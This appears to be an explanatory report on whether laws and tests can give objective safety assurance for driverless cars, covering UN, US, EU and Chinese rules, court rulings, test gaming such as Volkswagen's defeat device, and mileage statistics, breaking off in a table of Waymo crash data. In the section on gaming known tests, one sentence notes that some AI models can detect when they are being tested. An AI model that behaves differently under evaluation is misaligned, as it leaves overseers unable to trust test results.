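# Whether regulatory requirements can produce objective safety assurance for autonomous systems

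## What "objective safety assurance" means

Safety assurance is justified confidence that a machine is acceptably safe. A driverless car may be safe even if nobody has good reason to believe it, and its maker may be confident for poor reasons. In everyday speech, assurance is objective when it is based on more than the maker's word. Governments now write laws for driverless cars and other potentially harmful machines that operate without a person directing them, partly in the hope of obtaining such assurance. Regulators and engineers disagree about whether a law can provide it and about what "objective" should mean.

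Two policies from 2026 show the disagreement. In June, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved its first rules for fully driverless vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that each manufacturer must run an audited safety management system (its own procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring risk) and demonstrate that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The drafts rely more on these systems, on monitoring after release and on a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough) than on strict pass/fail tests. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, explained this to the forum in March, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

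The United States voted for the UN rules, but its own regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is planning a different kind of standard. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements" (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The UN rules emphasise judgement that outsiders have reviewed, while NHTSA's planned standard emphasises measurement that leaves little to judge. The two approaches overlap, since NHTSA also plans guidance on safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the UN rules include track tests.

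### The basic terms

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) adopts a definition of an autonomous system as one that can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision. This covers a robotaxi that decides when to change lanes, but not a robot that someone steers by remote control. Lawyers and engineers use the term automated driving system (ADS) for the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, which includes steering, braking, watching the road and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

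Every autonomous system has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its makers designed it to work, such as the streets of one city, below 70 km/h, without snow. A person keeps most machines within those limits, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that a driverless car has to do this itself. It should refuse a trip into a snowstorm, and it needs an acceptably safe response if snow starts falling mid-trip. A claim that the car is safe within its ODD is therefore incomplete until someone shows what the car does when it reaches those limits.

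A hazard is a potential source of harm. ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, such as a brake controller that stops responding. A driverless car can also be dangerous when every part is working, for instance when low sun blinds a camera. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these hazards, which come from gaps in the specification or the technical limits of the sensors and software.

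Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so frequent scraped bumpers and very rare deaths both count, with different weights. Koopman and Widen say the car industry usually takes hazards one at a time and reduces each until none is unreasonable on its own. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require quantifying the total risk. Suppose the public would accept one injury per million kilometres, and a car has twenty separate hazards that each cause 0.1 injuries per million kilometres. Each hazard is at a tenth of the limit, but the car as a whole causes two injuries per million kilometres, twice the limit. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, lists summing the risks as highly recommended.

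Most of the law uses unreasonable risk as its threshold. ISO 26262 defines this as risk that people judge unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is more measurable, defining risk as unreasonable if its overall level, for occupants and other road users, is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Someone still has to choose the comparison. The UN standard is a competent human driver, whereas an average over all manually driven vehicles includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a robotaxi could be safer than the average but less safe than a competent driver. An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Of 74 incidents in which San Francisco's fire department reported interference by robotaxis, 11 happened around the Tenderloin,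 a small and poor district.

Attempts to define the threshold tend to rely on judgement. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering society SAE proposed wording for the UN's guidance under which a performance problem is an unreasonable risk only when analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it presents an unreasonable risk. This is circular, and the circularity is hard to avoid. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a detailed method for building a safety case, but it assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists. Statistics can inform that definition, but choosing it requires judgement.

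Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements are the right ones for the real world. For example, a self-driving car may be required to stop for a school bus whose red lights are flashing. Testers verify that it does by repeatedly sending it towards such a bus on a track. To validate the requirement, they have to ask whether flashing lights are a good enough cue, since a child may step down from a bus whose lights have failed.

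### Repeatable, independent, accurate

People who call evidence objective may mean that it is repeatable, independent or accurate. Evidence is repeatable if different competent testers who follow the same procedure get the same result. It is independent if the result does not depend on the judgement or interest of the company under examination. It is accurate if the result tracks how often the system will cause harm in use. Measurement scientists already separate repeatability from accuracy. EE World Online's *What are accuracy error and repeatability in sensors* explains that the standard ISO 5725 distinguishes precision, the closeness of readings to one another, from trueness, their closeness to the real value. For example, a speedometer that always reads 5 km/h too low has high precision but poor trueness.

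A safety measurement can be repeatable and independent but still predict injuries poorly, as a hypothetical braking test shows. A driverless car approaches a dummy pedestrian at 50 km/h in clear daylight. It takes 0.3 seconds to react, covering about 4 metres, and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which takes almost 14 metres more. Ten laboratories with no tie to the manufacturer run the test, and all ten measure a stopping distance of 18 metres, to within about 10 centimetres. The legal limit is 20 metres, so the car passes. None of the laboratories tests the car in fog, where its sensors detect a pedestrian only 12 metres ahead. That leaves about 8 metres for braking after the reaction time, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h. In a foggy coastal city, the 18-metre result is almost useless for predicting how often the car will injure someone.

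A developer with complete driving logs and honest analysts may know its own crash rate accurately, even though no one outside the company can check it. Two experts with no stake in the outcome may read the same safety case and reach opposite verdicts, so their review is independent but not repeatable. The UN's drafters are working on this problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a text meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the new rules consistently.

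Morrison's "certainty" is certainty about compliance, which depends mainly on repeatability. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) sets out that the US statute requires a vehicle standard to be "stated in objective terms", with test procedures that let a manufacturer make sure its vehicle passes. The statute separately requires a standard to meet the need for motor vehicle safety. Accuracy has to come from meeting this second requirement through the choice of what to test, because running the tests carefully cannot make up for a poor choice.

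The fourth need is for safety evidence to stay valid when the system changes. If the manufacturer in the example sends out new software that alters how the car detects pedestrians, the 18-metre figure applies only to the earlier version. NHTSA faced this problem when it granted driverless vehicles exemptions from existing standards. It found that setting fixed conditions for a vehicle's whole life was often impractical, because a small low-speed service can grow into one with entirely different capabilities. It now issues operating permissions that it can revise. The EU regulation includes an identifier for the software relevant to an approval, which at least ties the evidence to a version.

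An autonomous system's surroundings can change even when its software doesn't. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of robotaxis that reports traced to a concert elsewhere in the area. The crowd had overloaded the mobile phone network, and the cars lost communications.

### What the law can require

Laws obtain safety evidence by imposing three kinds of duty. One is to pass a set test, like the 20-metre limit above. The result is pass or fail, and a company can run the test itself before it sells anything. The drawback is that someone has to anticipate conditions such as fog and write them into the test procedure.

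A duty to run and document a process makes the developer responsible for looking for hazards, choosing scenarios, testing against them and keeping records that an assessor can inspect. Citing the complexity of driving systems, the European Commission supplemented its performance requirements and tests with documentation in which manufacturers demonstrate freedom from unreasonable risk. This evidence can cover far more than any fixed list of tests, but it comes largely from the company. The application form also has an entry for the manufacturer's statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. How independent the assurance is depends on what the assessor does with the file.

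Finally, a law can oblige companies to disclose what happens in use. Under the EU regulation, in-service monitoring covers safety data gathered by the manufacturer and from other sources, while in-service reporting covers the data that the manufacturer hands over. Data from real roads bear most directly on accuracy because they include conditions such as fog and concerts, but they become available only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

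Countries differ over who decides that a vehicle complies, and when. Under self-certification, the American system, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets federal standards and sells it, and the regulator may test, investigate or seek a recall afterwards. Under type approval, the European system, an authority or a technical service acting for it examines the design, and the authority issues a certificate before sale. Parties to a 1958 UN treaty recognise one another's approvals. The UN's new regulation will be added to that treaty at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). Self-certification partly explains the American interest in objective tests, because a company that certifies its own vehicle needs a procedure that it can run alone and the regulator can later repeat. An authority that examines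 a design before sale can use a looser criterion, because it can keep asking questions until it issues the certificate.

### Two answers

Those who think law can produce objective assurance start from the fact that developers hold the evidence. A developer knows about its failed tests and near misses and has commercial reasons to keep them private. Legislators can require disclosure. Before NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, it learned of them haphazardly from the press, police referrals or companies that chose to contact it. Between June and December 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise. By July 2026, its follow-up with the companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

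These figures are good evidence that a mandate gives regulators facts they would otherwise have learned late or never. They are weaker evidence of safety assurance, because companies still write the reports, and a recall shows that someone found a fault but doesn't measure the remaining risk. Defenders of regulation would add that the law can also provide an independent check by giving an outside body the power to refuse approval, a check that developers have little reason to impose on themselves.

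The opposing answer is that law produces compliance, and that a system can comply fully while its safety remains unknown. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as "a legal, rather than scientific, assessment" in which an independent body determines whether a system conforms to the rules. Koopman and Widen call the US federal vehicle standards, which consist of specific tests for specific features, "necessary but not sufficient for safety".

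Adler and Klaes (2022) explain in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that an auditor can check every document a safety standard requires, but the argument for why those documents demonstrate safety stays implicit. It rests on assumptions made by the people who wrote the standard, for example that a safety function is something simple, like a light barrier that shuts down a machine. When the function is instead a learned model that must anticipate where a cyclist will go, the assumption fails, but the paperwork looks the same. Adler and Klaes add that traditional functional safety standards set target failure rates only for random hardware faults. For software, the standards list measures to apply, and a company can apply all of them without anyone learning how often the software will fail.

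A rule can also address the wrong outcome. In the EU regulation, a "minimal risk condition" is a stable, stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash. A robotaxi that halts in front of a fire engine would meet that definition. Nobody definitively showed that the San Francisco incidents harmed anyone, but the cars delayed emergency crews and took up their attention, and a definition based on crash risk covers neither effect.

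Both sides can accept the same facts. Someone who trusts regulation can grant that a file may be complete and still wrong, and reply that regulators should require better evidence, such as tests in fog and a comparison of the safety case with crash data once the cars are on the road. A sceptic will answer that somebody must still decide how much fog is enough, usually with data and expertise that the developer controls. The dispute is therefore about whether outsiders can check the link between the evidence a law requires and the harm a system actually causes. Adler and Klaes criticise existing standards but still see a role for regulation. They propose that manufacturers write down the missing argument, including its assumptions, so that an auditor can challenge it.

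## Pass-or-fail tests written into law

In the United States, the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards contain the pass-or-fail tests for vehicles. According to an NHTSA notice on automated driving (2020), each standard sets a minimum level for some aspect of a vehicle's performance. A standard must be practicable, meet the need for safety, and be "stated in objective terms". The brake standard for cars, a typical example, requires a car travelling at 100 km/h to stop within 70 metres and specifies the test conditions, including how hard the tester may press the pedal.

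Because manufacturers certify their own cars, NHTSA checks compliance after sales begin by buying some cars anonymously and running the same procedure. If a car fails, the agency can order a recall and seek a fine, and the size of the shortfall helps it judge how serious the failure is. This works less well for robotaxis because their operators usually keep them instead of selling them, and NHTSA acknowledged in 2020 that it can't anonymously buy vehicles that aren't for sale.

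NHTSA can order a recall of a car that passes every test if the car has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. The agency says the vast majority of recalls are unrelated to the standards.

The existing standards set tests for equipment and assume that a licensed human is driving. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a proposal to adapt the brake standard to driverless vehicles. The proposal would keep the stopping distances but drop design requirements tied to human drivers, such as the brake pedal. A driverless car's brakes would still have to stop the car within the required distance once its software applied them. NHTSA is still developing separate standards for whether the software applies the brakes when it should, such as when a child runs into the road.

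### What a court meant by "objective"

The leading decision on "objective terms" is *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Detroit. Standard 208 began in 1967 as a seat-belt rule, but few people wore belts. According to evidence before the court, 20 to 30% used lap belts and 1 to 5% used the lap and shoulder combination. NHTSA therefore rewrote the standard to require protection that works without any action by the occupant, which in practice meant airbags. The rule required every new car to pass crash tests by August 1975, including one into a fixed barrier at 30 mph (48 km/h), with readings from instruments in the test dummies below set injury limits. Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an importers' association challenged the rule.

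The court rejected most of the manufacturers' arguments, holding that NHTSA could demand technology that did not yet exist and could reasonably prefer airbags to belts. But it sided with them on objectivity. The judges required a compliance test to be "capable of producing identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated", to settle the question through a rational procedure, and to rely on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion. They reasoned that manufacturers certify their own compliance and risk penalties if the government's test disagrees with theirs.

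The dummy failed this requirement because the SAE specification that NHTSA had adopted was imprecise in three ways. The neck could be stiff or flexible, which changed the forces on the head. Laboratories could set up the test of the chest's springiness in widely different ways. The specification also had no precise rules for building the head, so the force reaching the sensor inside it could vary. Suppose the limit on chest deceleration is 60 g, and two dummies that both meet the specification record 55 g and 65 g in identical crashes. The same car could pass in the company's laboratory and fail in the government's without either laboratory making a mistake.

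SAE's own subcommittee had described the document as a guide for a research tool, and NHTSA defended it only as the best available. The agency promised not to hold a failed test against a manufacturer if differences between dummies explained the result. The court called this promise "illusory" because officials would have to judge whether the company had tested properly and whether the dummies were the cause. It struck out the dummy specification, left the rest of the standard in place and delayed the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after NHTSA had issued a better specification. NHTSA did so in 1973.

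Judge Miller dissented on this point. He thought "objective" meant only "measurable", and that NHTSA could set an injury limit first and let industry help develop the instrument. As a counterexample to the majority's definition, he cited Standard 208's requirement that the dummy stay inside the car during a rollover. Anyone can check that by looking, but the definition seemed to exclude a check by eye. A test of driving would raise the same difficulty. An observer can see that a car has blocked an ambulance, but a standard would have to define "blocked" in distances and times.

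The manufacturers had also argued that the dummy was a poor predictor of what happens to a human body. The judges did not need to decide this, because they had already rejected the dummy as inconsistent. Their definition of objectivity therefore requires repeatability but not accuracy, so a dummy with an exactly specified but unrealistic neck could have met it.

A later case shows that a measurable requirement can make vehicles more dangerous. NHTSA required heavy trucks to stop in much shorter distances without locking their wheels, which in effect forced manufacturers to fit antilock devices that were not ready. By NHTSA's account, failure rates were well over 50%, and some trucks lost their brakes entirely. In 1978 another appeals court invalidated the requirements. It held that the agency must first show, with reasonable probability, that a rule won't make the roads more dangerous. NHTSA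 cites this history as a reason for caution over automated driving.

### A numerical test for automated driving

UN Regulation 157 shows what a numerical rule for driving software can look like. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its speed within a motorway lane while the driver stays available to take over. One of its rules concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in from the next lane. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other vehicle intrudes, satisfies

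time to collision > relative speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Time to collision is the gap between the two vehicles divided by their relative speed, or how long they have before they touch if neither changes speed. A car that closes on another at speed *v* and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of *v*² ÷ (2 × 6) to match its speed. Dividing that gap by *v* gives the formula's first term, *v* ÷ (2 × 6), and the added 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes take hold.

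If the automated car is 10 m/s (36 km/h) faster, the threshold is 0.83 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds. The gap is then 11.8 metres, and the car closes 3.5 metres of it before braking and 8.3 metres while braking. At a relative speed of 20 m/s, the threshold rises to about 2 seconds and the gap grows to about 40 metres.

This rule requires the software to avoid some crashes that an attentive driver with a one-second reaction time could not. Such a driver, braking equally hard, would need 1.83 seconds at the lower speed. The test is also easy to repeat, so two laboratories with accurate positioning equipment should agree on whether a car passed.

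The formula leaves out much of what makes a cut-in dangerous. It assumes that the other vehicle keeps a steady speed, but a driver who cuts in may brake immediately for a queue ahead. It also uses the same braking figure for every road surface. On a slippery road where the tyres allow only 4 m/s², the car would need 1.6 seconds. With only 1.2 seconds, it would hit the other vehicle at a relative speed of about 20 km/h, even though it could pass the same test on a dry track.

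Below the threshold, the formula doesn't require the car to avoid the crash, so software that brakes hard and software that barely reacts get the same result. The formula also doesn't account for what happened before the other vehicle cut in. A careful driver who sees traffic slowing in the next lane slows down in case someone pulls out. One automated car might do the same and rarely face a tight cut-in, while another might hold its speed and face one every day. Both could pass despite having very different crash rates. The regulation also requires an audit of the manufacturer's documentation, partly because tests of this kind aren't enough on their own.

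### The American plan

The United States has no equivalent rule for driving software. NHTSA said in its 2020 notice that writing one would be premature. The agency proposed to concentrate on four functions: sensing the surroundings, recognising what is there, planning a response and controlling the vehicle. It asked the public which parts of these should be regulated. It warned that a standard written too early might measure the wrong thing and create a false sense of security. It also had no vehicles to try a test on, because none were on sale.

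The notice outlined several possible standards. One would send vehicles through an obstacle course with varying weather, traffic and behaviour by other road users. NHTSA thought this might be a necessary baseline but doubted it would be sufficient, because no physical course could reproduce the range of situations on real roads. Another would require software to drive defensively, so that it seldom came close to a crash. That would reduce some risks, but its effect would depend heavily on how well each company implemented it.

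Differences between systems add to the problem. One company's system may work only on motorways and another's only at low speed in a city centre, so a common set of tests might suit neither.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members made nearly 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the country, agreed that it was too soon to decide on new standards. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, wanted minimum performance standards. Four years later, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) still proposed only a voluntary evaluation programme.

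The present plan goes further. According to an entry in the federal government's 2026 regulatory agenda, NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies", things an automated vehicle must be able to do, and to assess them with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. The plan also includes metrics to predict and track the safety outcomes linked to each competency. These metrics could matter more than the tests, because if cars that score well on a competency crash as often as cars that score badly, the regulator will know that it chose the wrong test.

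A pass-or-fail test for how driverless vehicles behave at emergency scenes will be hard to write. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes a letter of 8 July in which NHTSA told developers that their vehicles had repeatedly interfered with police and other emergency crews. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke or traffic cones. The letter set no performance standard, and to write one NHTSA would have to decide how many cones or how much smoke a car must respond to, and how quickly it must move aside. A bill in Congress would order NHTSA to make a rule within two years, and would itself require vehicles to comply within two minutes when officials order them to avoid an area. Timing a company's cars would show whether they met that limit, but not whether they recognise a fire when nobody has sent an order.

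The timetable looks doubtful. The agenda entry lists the work at the "prerule stage", with no legal deadline, and gives October 2026 as the date for an advance notice. By early December there was no clear sign that NHTSA had published the notice, in which it would only ask questions. The agency would still have to propose a text, take comments and issue a final rule. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA's head, Morrison, wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. But the research project meant to support the standard, a $5 million effort, is due to last three years, and Fischer reports that NHTSA announced it on 30 July 2026. The agency would have to finish the rule before the research ended or miss its target.

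Deadlines can slip even for a function much narrower than driving. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a two-year delay for a standard on brakes that engage automatically when a driver fails to brake.

### China's mandatory rules

China has moved faster. *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the government announced standards on 4 August 2026 that take effect on 1 July 2027. They cover both robotaxis and cars that need a human backup. Manufacturers must provide safe ways to switch automated driving on and off, monitor whether a backup driver is ready to take over, and tell buyers about the system's limits.

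An inspector can check fairly easily whether a car has an override. It is much harder to write a pass-or-fail test for the central demand, that an automated system be as safe as human drivers, because this requires comparing outcomes, and no short track test can measure how often a car will crash. A firm compliance date does not settle how anyone will show that a system has met that demand. China also backed UN Regulation 185, the new rules for driverless vehicles.

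### Small samples and known tests

Fixed scenarios cover very little of what a car will meet. Suppose eight features describe a cut-in: the speeds of the two vehicles, the gap, the sideways speed, the road surface, the light, the curve of the road and the type of vehicle. With ten possible values for each, this one manoeuvre has 100 million combinations. At 50 runs a day, a test track would need almost 5,500 years to try them all.

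Testers don't need to try every case if results from a few carry over to the rest, as they largely do with brakes. A car that stops within 70 metres from 100 km/h will normally stop in less from 90 km/h, so testers can try a hard case and assume the car will pass easier ones. They can't rely on this with software that has learned to recognise objects from examples. It may detect a pedestrian in a dark coat at 30 metres and again at 20, yet miss the same person at 25 because a street lamp is shining from behind them. Testers therefore can't be sure which cases are hard, and often find out from what happens on the road. Claims Journal reports that Waymo, the leading American robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed.

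Publishing a test creates a different problem, because a manufacturer can design a product to pass it. Volkswagen did this with diesel emissions. In the official laboratory test, a car's wheels turn on rollers while the driver follows a published pattern of speeds and hardly moves the steering wheel. The US Environmental Protection Agency found in 2015 that Volkswagen's software recognised these conditions from the steering position, speed, running time and air pressure, and then switched the emission controls fully on. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

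Volkswagen sold nearly half a million such cars in the United States. The laboratory results were repeatable throughout, and official testers could obtain them independently. The discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions came to light after researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

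A company can also design to a test without breaking any law. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group, rates how well cars protect the driver when only a front corner hits a barrier. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one would have earned the same rating on the passenger's side. Some manufacturers had strengthened the side used for the rating.

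A driverless car has far more information than Volkswagen's engine controller did. It can determine its position to within centimetres and use its cameras to tell a foam dummy from a person. A developer could cheat by programming the car to drive more cautiously on a known test track, or might unintentionally produce a milder version of the same fault by training its software heavily on the standard dummies. Some AI models raise a similar problem because they can detect when they are being tested.

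### Changing the test

A regulator could make the test less predictable by publishing the range of possible scenarios and drawing a random selection for each vehicle. Developers could then no longer tune their software to a handful of cases, and the results would provide some evidence of how the vehicle performs across the whole range.

Choosing scenarios at random can make results much less repeatable. If a car fails 2% of the scenarios in the range and must pass 50 random ones without a failure, it has a 36% chance of passing. If two laboratories each draw their own scenarios, there is a 46% chance that one passes the car and the other fails it. With 500 runs, both laboratories would almost certainly fail that car, but they would disagree just as often about a car that fails 0.2% of scenarios.

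Random tests may satisfy the wording of the Chrysler decision, since a laboratory can record any run and repeat it exactly. They fit the court's reasoning less well, because a manufacturer could not know in advance whether its car would pass the scenarios the government chose. A rule could avoid this problem by requiring success everywhere in the published range and letting the regulator test any scenario within it. Standard 208 has long done something similar by setting its frontal crash test at any speed up to a maximum. This gives manufacturers clear notice, but they must then vouch for scenarios they have never tried. Engineers can calculate how a crash structure will perform at untested speeds, but predicting how learned software will behave in untested scenarios is the problem the test was meant to solve.

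Hidden scenarios are harder to game, but they are also harder to reconcile with American law, which requires a standard to give reasonable notice of the required performance and of how the agency will check it. In 1998 a federal appeals court overturned a recall order against Chrysler because NHTSA had not made clear where testers should place a block in a seat-belt test. An undisclosed scenario would seem to give even less notice. Hidden tests fit better where an authority approves vehicles before sale, because a developer that fails can fix the vehicle without facing penalties for cars already on the road. Even there, a scenario is no longer hidden once a developer has been tested on it.

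If the regulator regularly renews the set of tests, it doesn't need to keep them secret and can publish each new set in advance. But developers can tune to each set as it appears, and passes from different years no longer mean the same thing. In the United States, NHTSA says that the research and consultation behind a standard often take a long time. A new set might therefore arrive after the software it was meant to test had changed.

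Emissions regulators had to make these trade-offs after the Volkswagen case. The European Union made its testing more realistic by adding tests on public roads, where traffic, hills and weather vary, but it set a looser limit for them. From 2017 it let new models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in the road tests, partly because portable instruments are less exact and road conditions less controlled, and partly to give manufacturers time to adapt.

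The US Environmental Protection Agency kept its published test and announced extra ones that it would not describe beforehand. It used them to look for cheating software, which the law already banned. NHTSA could similarly use published tests to define compliance with a standard and surprise tests to help find defects, which it can pursue even in a car that meets every standard. A car that failed a surprise test would not automatically be illegal. The agency would have to show that the failure revealed an unreasonable risk, which would require knowing how often the same situation arises on the road.

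## Statistical evidence from miles driven

A long enough record of driving on public roads can measure how often a driverless car crashes, which a short track test can't. The rate of the worst crashes is hard to measure because they are rare. In 2013, about one person died on American roads for every 92 million miles driven.

### Miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small probability, *r*, of a fatal crash in every mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next. Its chance of driving one mile without a fatal crash is 1 − *r*, and its chance of driving *n* such miles is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If its maker wants to show that *r* is below some limit, the worry is that a car exactly at the limit could have a clean record by luck. To claim the limit with confidence *C*, the maker has to drive until the chance of that luck falls to 1 − *C*:

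(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *r*). When *r* is tiny, ln(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r*, so

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *r*

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is very close to 3, so the maker needs about three divided by the limit.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, applied this formula to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The result was 275 million miles driven without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

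The 95% confidence level means that a car no better than the human average would have at most a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. It is not the probability that the car is safe. Many cars that are safer than the human average would also fail the test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of covering that distance without a death, and a car with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. A company can continue the test after a fatal crash, but it then needs 435 million miles in total for the same confidence, and 578 million after a second.

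Measuring the rate precisely, or showing that it is lower than the human rate, takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock worked out the miles for deaths, for reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) and for reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles):

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
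| Rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row requires so many miles because the difference between the two rates has to be distinguishable from chance. Over 275 million miles, one would expect three deaths with human drivers and 2.4 with cars that are 20% safer, but chance alone commonly changes such a count by one or two. Over 11 billion miles, the expected counts are about 124 and 99, and chance changes them by about ten, so the difference is usually detectable. Even then, if a fleet really is 20% safer, there is a one-in-five chance that the data will fail to show it is safer. If the improvement is only 5%, the required distance rises to 215 billion miles.

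Large improvements and improvements in common kinds of crash are much easier to detect. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release, at least for deaths and injuries. The 100-car fleet they assumed in their calculations was larger than any they knew of in 2016.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced a stricter version of this problem decades earlier. Aviation authorities ask that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For a car averaging 25 mph, that limit would be about 270 times stricter than the rate of deaths from human driving on American roads. In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA, and Littlewood and Strigini in London, each asked whether anyone could demonstrate such a rate for software before putting it into service.

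The zero-failure formula requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would cut this to 340 years. Butler and Finelli also examined a common workaround, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions outvote a faulty one. Three mediocre programs could form a highly reliable system if they failed independently, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Showing that the versions are independent enough would take as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable.

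According to Littlewood and Strigini, if an assessor has no strong prior opinion and sees a program run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only about one half. To forecast a billion failure-free hours after ten thousand hours of testing, the assessor must have been nearly certain before the test that the software was that reliable. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which Strigini co-wrote, calls such requirements "ultra-high reliability". Airliners may have achieved such reliability in service, but the flying that could confirm it came after certification.

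### Adding what the assessor already knows

The zero-failure formula leaves out everything the assessor knew before the car went on the road. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and revises those probabilities as the miles accumulate. But few assessors can defend a probability for every possible rate, and when there are few or no failures, arbitrary starting probabilities can decide the result.

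Zhao and colleagues developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference. It lets an assessor give only a statement such as "I am 90% confident that this car meets its design goal," rather than a full set of starting probabilities. Many sets fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the car.

In one example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the claim to be tested is that the car is at least as safe as they are. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal. The least favourable assumption about the other 10% is that the car is only just worse than a human driver, because such a car is hard to detect. The starting odds are then 9 to 1 that the car meets the goal, and 95% confidence in the claim requires odds of 19 to 1. The driving record must therefore be 19 ÷ 9, or about 2.1, times as likely for a car that meets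 the goal as for one just worse than a human driver. The chance of driving 69 million miles without a death is 99% for the first car and 47% for the second, which gives the required ratio.

The strong prior opinion reduces the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. An assessor who is only 10% confident that the system meets the goal starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, more than the simple formula gives.

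Assessors can repeat the arithmetic, but they must use judgement to form the opinion that goes into it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this opinion could be based on simpler safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car when the main software fails, because engineers can verify these by established methods. The assessor would then ask what share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Nobody yet has a long record of this kind for learned driving software, so two honest assessors could require driving distances that differ sevenfold.

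The method also requires many more miles once people have died. In another example, the goal is to show a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers. With 43 deaths, this method requires 79 billion miles, while RAND's requires about 5 billion.

All these calculations treat each mile as an independent trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to cases where the assessor doubts this assumption, and finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures. The doubt is reasonable for a robotaxi fleet, because thousands of cars run the same software and a single power cut can affect many of them at once.

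### Waymo's record

Waymo has by far the largest published record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company takes its crash data from the reports federal rules require it to file, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so Waymo weights each district by how much Waymo cars drive there. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. It does not adjust the other two outcomes.

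| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
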